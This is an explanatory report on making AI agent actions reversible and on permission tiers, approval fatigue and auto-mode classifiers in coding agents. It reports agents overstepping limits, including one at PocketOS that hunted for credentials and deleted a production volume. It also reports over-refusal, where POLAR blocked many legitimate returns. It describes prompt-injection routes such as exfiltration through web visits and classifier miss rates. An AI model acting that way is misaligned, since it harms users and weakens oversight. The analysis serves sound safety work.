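A developer can follow this rule by redesigning the agent's tools to make more actions reversible, and by having the agent stop or ask before taking the rest. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy based on their classes of action. The agent asks before a compensable action (R2) unless its user has approved a budget in advance. It asks every time before an action that is hard to recover from (R3). It never takes an irreversible action (R4) on its own authority, but a person can authorise one.

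### Making more actions reversible

Ordinary software already contains most of the methods a developer would need.

| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes a message and a person sends it | The person sends it without reading it |
| Delayed sending | The mail system holds each message for a few minutes | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Recoverable deletion | Deleted data goes to a trash folder first | The retention period ends |
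| Snapshot | The system saves a copy of its data before a change | Restoring the copy erases later work |
| Preview | A command lists what it would delete | The data changes before the real deletion |
| Held payment | The bank reserves the money and the shop collects it later | The shop collects before anyone objects |
| Compensating step | The agent cancels a booking or issues a refund | The cancellation is expensive or too late |

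Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging tasks so that irreversible steps come late. If an agent compares flights, checks the calendar and drafts the itinerary before it pays for anything, a customer who changes their mind before the payment loses no money.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) combines several of these methods. An agent's file changes go into a hidden copy of the workspace that looks to the agent like the real one, and its emails and other outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks the changes and messages together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all. Cordon extends Jim Gray's advice to delay real actions by also checking whether policy and the user's instructions allow the result.

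An outbox works best when sending the message is the last step of the task. If later steps depend on a reply, as they do when an agent arranges a meeting, a developer has to split the task and check each part.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that saves each file's contents before an agent changes it. The user can then rewind the agent's conversation and files to an earlier point. Rewinding does not affect anything that has already left the computer, such as code the agent has sent to a shared server, and the saved copies eventually expire.

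Few systems go further than this. In their review of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding and colleagues found that the ability to undo outside effects, such as payments, was the rarest capability. Most of the systems also kept no record of which actions had relied on which stored facts, so an owner who discovers that an agent has been using a false supplier address would not know which orders to correct. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes compensation in its design but acknowledges that existing products fall furthest short there. It also says that when several agents have worked on the same data, reversing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others.

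### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the general argument for caution in 1974, in papers about land. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or leave it standing, and it knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not the forest. The usual method is to estimate the forest's average value and compare that with the value of the crops. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, saw that this method ignores an advantage of waiting. The government can learn more about the forest and still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing. Henry, whose example was a ring road through the forests around Paris, proved that planners who rely on averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

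Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods, and their version carries over easily to an agent. Suppose the agent can act today, or wait until tomorrow, when it will know whether the action is right. Acting today brings an extra gain *B*. There is a probability *q* that the action is wrong, in which case it causes a loss *L* that nobody can reverse. If the action is right, the agent will take it either way, so only the extra gain and the possible loss matter. Acting today is better when:

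**B > q × L**

Suppose a shop's agent is ready to email every customer about a sale. Sending the email today instead of tomorrow would bring in an extra $50. But the price has a 5% chance of being wrong, which would cost the shop $2,000 in orders it has to honour. The expected loss of $100 is more than the $50 gain, so the agent should wait for somebody to confirm the price. If the delay would cost $150 in sales, the agent should send the email today.

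The $100 is the value of being able to wait and learn, which economists call quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing when it cannot resolve the uncertainty. If nobody will check the price overnight, the shop loses $50 by waiting and is no safer.

The argument doesn't forbid irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher, quoted by Fisher and Hanemann, wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The argument also changes if people can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some drilling. How much depends on how many wells it takes to find out. Similarly, a shop may have to let its agent send some emails to learn how customers react.

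Quasi-option value can also be small compared with ordinary errors in estimating costs. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's basic values correctly. A shop that badly underestimates the cost of leaking a customer's address will make poor decisions even if it values delay carefully.

### When a check is worth its cost

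The same reasoning shows when an agent should stop for a check. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being wrong, and it gains 10 if right and loses 100 if wrong. A perfect check reduces the payoff by 1 and cancels the action if it is wrong.

**Acting at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5**

**Checking first: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5**

Now suppose somebody can undo the error, so that it costs only 5.

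**Acting at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25**

Checking first still yields 8.5, so it is no longer worthwhile. With these figures, checking breaks even when an error causes a loss of 20, or 40 if the check catches only half of the errors.

Making the action reversible is worth 0.75 more per action than even a perfect check. A firm that can provide an undo function for less than that should build it rather than hire a checker. If it can't, the check is worth buying at 1. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to keep the status quo while new information comes in.

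Checking only irreversible tool calls could also keep the number of checks low. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, only 8 in every 1,000 would need a check.

### A test on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks: AgentDojo, which exposes agents to prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. They counted the points in the recorded tool calls where different rules would have made the agent ask for approval. Of the runs, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 contained an attack. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could identify the action responsible.

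| Rule | Harmful actions questioned, of 29 | Approval points in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard tracks what has happened in a run. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes visiting a web page, because an attacker can tell an agent to open a web address containing the user's password, which the site's owner can read in the site's records.

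All 11 of the additional harmful actions depended on this treatment of web visits. When Waghmare and Sufi classed the visits as ordinary reads, their rule did no better than the simple one. This is good evidence that visiting a web page can be an irreversible disclosure, but weaker evidence for the rest of the classification. They didn't test a simple read/write rule that counted web visits as writes, which might have done about as well.

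The experiment has other limits. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Nobody was asked to approve anything, so the results don't show how many harmful actions people would have refused. The number of cases, 29, is also small. Even if they were a random sample, a guard that misses one harmful action in ten would have about a 5% chance of catching all 29.

Waghmare and Sufi had also hoped their rule would reduce approval prompts, but it would have produced nine more than the read/write rule. It would have averaged about 1.6 prompts per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have had none. Saving a copy before file edits would have removed only one of the 1,904 approval points. The recorded runs included only 59 additions to files, and a saved copy cannot undo a booking or a message.

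### Refusing instead of asking

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, checks whether an agent's action can be undone before allowing it. For each tool, a person first records which other tool would reverse it and how completely. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these records for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores the sequence from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1, a cancellation with a fee scores a little over 0.8, and an action with no remedy scores 0. The weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence, and POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

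Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six mostly small models and three kinds of customer service. The average score improved in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had refused 150 of that model's attempts to process a return and 103 of its attempts to process an exchange. Many of these attempts were probably legitimate, since customers often contact a shop to return or exchange something.

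The airline gains may not come from POLAR's search for ways to undo actions. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact reversals. The airline notes contain none, so it refused nearly every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They acknowledge they have not shown a benefit beyond cautious refusal. The benchmark also scores completed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

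The invented example may explain why refusing helps some models and hurts others. Refusing an action yields 0, which is worse than the 4.5 from acting without a check. Refusing is better only if the agent is wrong more than about one time in 11. On the airline tasks, the four models that improved with POLAR had the lowest scores without it, and the two strongest models did worse with it. The comparison is loose because a benchmark score is not an error rate, but a firm with a reasonably good agent should prefer asking to refusing. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer to confirm, but their records of its results conflicted, so they reported no comparison.

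### Wrong labels and harmless steps

Any such rule depends on somebody classifying the actions correctly. Developers of Model Context Protocol tools can add hints, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own registry across 481 tools. The two differed on whether the agent should ask first for 61 tools. The registry was stricter for 20 and the hints for 41, and nobody has established which was right.

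Even a well-known undo command can remove the wrong change. In another of their tests, an agent committed a change in Git, and then a colleague committed another. The usual command for undoing a commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

In the invented example, treating an irreversible action as undoable loses 4, while treating an undoable action as irreversible wastes only 0.75 on an unnecessary check. With these figures, a developer should let the agent act without a check only when at least 84% sure that the undo will work. This supports Waghmare and Sufi's decision to count unknown tools as irreversible, and it is a good reason to test an undo function before relying on it.

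Actions can do harm in combination even when each one is labelled correctly. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating a fault reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to the team's chat. Reading the logs is harmless and posting an update is routine, but together they may disclose the key. They built 45 such workflows, all of which did harm when the agent ran without protection. Their versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 because it traces where each piece of information came from and checks the whole task before releasing anything.

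Cordon's perfect score is less impressive because its developers also designed the test, and the test workflows targeted the weakness that Cordon addresses. The workflows still show that a developer can't rely on classifying an agent's tools once and then judging each action separately. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard reflects the same concern.

### Harm from reversible actions and from waiting

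An action can do serious damage before anybody reverses it, as when the mistaken payment leaves the shop unable to pay its rent. In the invented example, an error that can be undone costs 5. If it costs 50 instead, the agent should check first, because that is above the break-even point of 20. Waghmare and Sufi partly allow for this by putting changes to access and availability, such as locking employees out of a system, in R3.

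Failing to act can also have irreversible effects. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm they can't yet measure should pay to keep the option of preventing it, but he recognises that any choice may cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on prevention or to reverse the warming that happens while they wait.

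Agents face smaller versions of this problem. If an airline is holding a cheap fare until midnight and the agent asks for approval at 11 p.m., when its user is asleep, the fare will be gone by morning. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a later action could still achieve similar benefits with similarly low harm. Sending a newsletter the next morning would preserve almost all of the benefit, while booking the flight then would preserve hardly any of the benefit of the cheap fare.

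Sometimes the agent can gain time by taking a reversible action. It might book a room with free cancellation, or suspend a suspicious account rather than delete it. Where no such action exists, the developer or user has to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers its request for approval. Always refusing to act is simple, but it treats a fare that may expire the same as a newsletter that can be sent later.

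### When the job is to act irreversibly

The most serious practical objection to these limits is that people use agents largely to do irreversible things. A customer service agent that can't send replies is only a drafting tool, and a purchasing agent eventually has to buy something.

Eisenach and colleagues measured how restricting an agent's actions affects its programming. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks in their harness. With a shell, a tool that runs almost any command, the model solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without the shell, it could take only actions that the harness could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance, and it solved 27.0%, about a third fewer. The harness itself also lowered the success rate, since the same model solved 59.5% in Claude Code with the permission checks turned off.

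They also tried keeping the shell and having a second model review each command. The reviewer eventually judged about 90% of the commands safe, and about 6% led the agent to switch to a safer tool. The two models failed to agree on 2.4%, and a person would have had to decide those. Review didn't significantly change the number of tasks solved, but it required about 85% more calls to the models. This suggests that a rule can cover a broad class of commands without sending every one to a person, though it doesn't show that the reviewer was right about the commands it called safe.

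Their harness also allows some irreversible actions within limits set in advance. For example, the agent may send code to a shared server without asking if a person has already named the servers it can use. A shop could similarly let its agent send order emails without asking, as long as the harness ensures that order details go only to the address on the order. Each email would still be irreversible, and the agent could still send the right customer the wrong delivery date.

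## Permission tiers and their defaults

A shop owner who connects an agent to the shop's email has to decide what the agent may do without asking. Agent makers usually offer a few settings for this, called permission tiers. The names differ between products, but most tiers are versions of these six.

| Tier | What the shop's email agent would do |
|---|---|
| Read only | Look up orders and messages but change nothing |
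| Act within a boundary | Write and edit drafts freely but send nothing |
| Ask first | Show the owner each email and wait for approval |
| Act unless a classifier objects | Send each email unless a second model blocks it |
| Act freely | Send any email without a check |
| Never | Refuse to send out the customer list, whoever asks |

An owner can mix them, for example by letting the agent read freely, ask before refunds and never export the customer list.

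The default is the tier that applies until somebody chooses another. It matters most to people who never open the settings, who are also the least likely to have knowingly accepted a risk. But a strict default can't protect everyone, because some users loosen it. Claude Code used to start in manual mode, which asks before most edits and commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off altogether.

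### Three products compared

The table matches the tiers with settings in Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT when a user connects it to other apps, such as email. The matches are approximate. For instance, "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely, but also lets it make changes with the user's approval.

| Tier | Claude Code | Codex | ChatGPT with connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
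| Read only | Plan mode | Read-only sandbox | Allow read actions |
| Act within a boundary | Accept edits | Ask for approval, inside the workspace | No close match |
| Ask first | Manual | Ask for approval, outside the workspace | Always ask |
| Act unless a classifier objects | Auto | Approve for me | Allow low-risk actions |
| Act freely | Bypass permissions | Full access | Allow all actions |
| Never | Deny rules | Rules that forbid a command | Refusal of some sensitive requests |

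Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, after a staged release that began in March. Deny rules apply in every mode, even when the user has turned the other checks off. A project's settings file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, which presumably prevents a downloaded project from loosening supervision of the agent that opens it.

In Codex, a sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the agent can do routine work inside the sandbox without asking, which reduces approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving too many. By default, Codex can edit files and run ordinary commands in its workspace but must ask before it uses the internet or changes anything elsewhere. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a guide partly in Chinese, advises users to start with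 this setting for most tasks. In the desktop app, the two looser modes don't appear in the menu until the user enables them in the settings.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from May 2026, ties the agent's freedom to whether the user can undo a mistake. Codex recommends letting the agent edit a folder if it is under version control, and read-only access if it isn't. Codex also keeps Git's record of the project read-only, although that record sits inside the workspace. An agent confined to the sandbox could therefore ruin every file in the project but not the saved copies, a protection that PocketOS's ordinary backups lacked.

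"Approve for me" sends the agent's requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same. In Claude Code's auto mode, a sandbox is optional, so the classifier may be the main barrier between the agent and the rest of the computer.

A setting's name can be misleading. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes OpenAI's removal of a Codex option called "full-auto", which, despite its name, had kept the agent's edits within its workspace.

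OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, deleting a record and making a purchase among the actions that may need extra review because they affect other services, expose private information or are hard to undo. ChatGPT may refuse such a request instead of asking the user about it. The usual account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but the option may appear in the settings for a particular app.

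Browser agents can have a longer "never" list. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the company's browser agent may not make purchases, trade shares or permanently delete email in any mode. A rule like that would have stopped Operator from buying Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, but it also makes the agent useless to anyone who wants it to buy things. The list doesn't include sending messages, so in automatic mode, the default in the newer side panel, the agent can apparently send an email that can't be unsent, even though it isn't allowed to buy a returnable book. Anthropic advises users to watch the agent closely, or switch to manual approval, when the work involves money or messages sent in their name.

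### What is left for the user to do

Permission tiers describe what an agent may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, instead classifies agents by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
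3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and feedback.
4. **Approver.** The user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't steer it.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the user is a consultant, or a collaborator if they edit the plan themselves. In manual mode, the user is an approver, but is asked for approval much more often than the fourth level describes. Auto mode moves the user closer to being an observer because the classifier grants most of the approvals.

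The essay's main claim is that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. A very capable agent can ask before every step, and a weak one can run alone if its job is simple. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that does sums all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but can't do much damage. Codex makes a similar distinction, using approvals to control autonomy and the sandbox to control what the agent can do with it.

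Under one proposal in the essay, an independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment could invalidate the certificate. This rule would apply to a shop that connects its delivery assistant to the refund system six months after installing the assistant.

These levels describe the role a design gives the user, but the user may perform that role badly. An agent whose user approves risky actions with one click, without reading, is about as dangerous as one that never asks. The essay makes a similar point about agents that need only a simple approval, and leaves open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping".

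### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents approve nearly all permission requests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the share was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week, the terminal version of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, asked permission for 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had told Kiro from the start to trust every tool.

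A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests from agents working inside the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Claude Code users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans are easier to read than commands, and users see far fewer of them. But a rejection often means only that the user wants a different approach, since the button is labeled "No, keep planning". The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

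Frequent prompts also push people towards weaker settings. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One had written a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals off.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to keep the check and remove most of the interruptions. Each action goes through up to three steps:

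1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with anything the user's narrower rules permit.
2. It allows most edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends the user's broadest permission rules, such as one that lets it run any Python program. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

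The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the agent's tools, which might contain a prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the shop's passwords to an unfamiliar website. If the agent tries to do so, that attempt is reason enough for the classifier to block it, even without the file's contents. The drawback, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one it made up.

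When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's current default blocks include deploying to live systems, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and deleting stored resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The March rules also covered searching for spare credentials. These rules cover what the agent at PocketOS did when it looked for a token and deleted a volume. But PocketOS was using another company's tool, and nobody knows whether the classifier would have flagged these actions as dangerous.

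A user can add limits during the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces them until the user lifts them, unless compaction removes the message, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. Permission given in conversation has to be specific. Telling the agent it may force-push isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. This requirement appears to be a response to the misjudged consent behind most of the early misses.

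In tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but by itself it would have blocked 850 of 10,000 ordinary ones (8.5%). The slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. It cut the mistaken blocks to about 40, but it also added misses by releasing some actions that the first stage had been right to stop. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

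*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test that April, found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, which were much harder than everyday ones.

The exemption for edits inside the project leaves a gap, because version control can restore an edited file but not data that the edited program has deleted, such as the shop's old orders.

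### Testers against the classifier

Before changing the default in August, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

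| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic attributes the result partly to fatigue, and the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked did fall from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, testers approved about five in six of these commands, so showing them fewer prompts would not, by itself, have made them good reviewers.

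The setting may explain part of this. The testers weren't working on their own projects, had nothing to lose, and may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. A programmer whose own customer records are at stake would probably read more carefully. Still, people would have to be about six and a half times as good as these testers to match the classifier. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier, whose known weakness is judging whether the user has consented.

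The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, and a model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

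Both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had 63 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users' choice of mode could also account for part of the gap.

Anthropic was studying its own product and had reasons to want a favourable result. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, and its newest models are more useful when they can work unattended for longer. The large gap in the tester study is hard to dismiss for those reasons, but the smaller gap in the flagged sessions could easily have another cause.

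Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was one of two outside organisations that tested auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is encouraging because it means the patch did more than block the examples Apollo had shared.

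Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is only weak evidence that auto mode's classifier works, because even with no permission checks, the same attacks succeeded just 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the current version may do better.

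The programmer Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't make them safe, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and he wants more independent confirmation. He also doesn't see how any classifier could stop one kind of attack, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the program that fetches the files is malicious.

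### What a question is worth

The earlier example of when to stop for a check shows how much the catch rates matter. In that example, a right action gained 10, an error lost 100 and happened 5% of the time, and a check subtracted 1. Acting at once gained 4.5 on average, and acting after a perfect check gained 8.5. The catch rates from the tester study give two more results.

**A prompt that catches 13.6% of errors: 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.864 × 100 − 1 = 4.18**

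**A classifier that catches 89% at almost no cost: 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.11 × 100 = 8.95**

Asking for approval is worse than not asking if the reviewers perform like the testers. Reviewers have to catch at least 20% of the errors for a prompt to be worthwhile, and the testers caught fewer than that even at the start of a session. Mistakenly blocking 0.4% of the correct actions would hardly affect the classifier's result, worsening it by less than 0.04.

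Even the perfect reviewer yields slightly less than the classifier, because asking about every action costs more than the few errors the classifier misses. The two break even when an error costs about 182, and above that a careful reviewer is worth the interruption. At an error cost of 1,000, the classifier yields 4 and the perfect reviewer still yields 8.5. An inattentive reviewer isn't much help. With a catch rate of 13.6% and the same error cost, the owner loses 34.7 and would do better not to use the agent for that job.

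Whether a permission prompt is worthwhile also depends on how often actions are wrong. Suppose interrupting the owner does 1 unit of harm and a wrong action does 100. If only one action in 100 is wrong, even a prompt that catches every error prevents an average of 1 unit of harm per action, which just offsets the interruption. Owners use their attention best when they save it for actions that are unusually likely to be wrong or would be unusually harmful if they were.

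### What experienced users do

In early 2026, before it released auto mode, Anthropic studied how users' oversight of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions, according to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

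The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Experienced users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. Manual approval was also the default, and Anthropic notes that they may have just changed a setting they disliked. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase in interruptions as small and concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the beginning, so they may always have trusted it more than those who gave up.

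Watching works best when the agent is slow or its mistakes are easy to undo. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the file. To save PocketOS's database, Jer Crane would have had to be looking at the right screen and act within nine seconds. An experienced user's habits may therefore suit code edits much better than emails or deletions.

Agents can handle some of the oversight themselves by stopping to check in with the user. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. This helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent that confidently misunderstands the request has no reason to ask.

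### Choosing a default

The companies take different approaches. OpenAI still recommends that Codex users start by approving requests themselves, which is tolerable because the sandbox lets most actions run without approval. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues based on use inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. Without the automatic reviewer, a person would have had to decide on the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases.

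OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes different settings for the company's own staff, which turn on automatic review, rule out full access and require approval for unfamiliar websites. This may be reasonable if the company can rely on its own network controls and security team, which a home user doesn't have. The automatic reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a test of synthetic cases, but OpenAI warns that testers found ways to mislead it.

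The best argument for asking is that only the user knows what they want. Asking may also work better outside programming. A shopkeeper who can't judge a shell command can easily judge "Send Maria Garcia's order to this address?", and would probably notice a wrong name. None of these studies tested prompts like that, so the testers' 13.6% is weak evidence about agents that send email or shop.

Anthropic relies on the classifier, while other makers also have the agent ask the user about some actions. Kiro's new setting approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and asks the user when the classification is uncertain. OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar mode. Classifiers don't tire as human reviewers do, but every customer relies on the same one. An attacker who finds a gap in it can use it against all of them until the maker patches it, which is a wider risk than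 a careless person endangering one project.

The third approach is to save people's attention for plans and irreversible actions. Anthropic supports parts of this too, with a plan mode that it says moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, and with rules that users can set for each kind of action. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but make it ask before inviting someone to a meeting. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people will do this job. But a plan can't cover actions nobody expects. No plan for PocketOS's routine task would have included deleting a volume, because the agent decided to do that only after it ran into a login problem. Something else has to check departures from the plan, and the evidence favours a classifier over a tired person.

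Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But users may not know when an agent is about to make such a change. Jason Lemkin and Crane both had reason to think their agents were working away from live data, so neither had an obvious reason to watch more closely. Willison concludes that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm, a precaution that works even when no one is paying attention.
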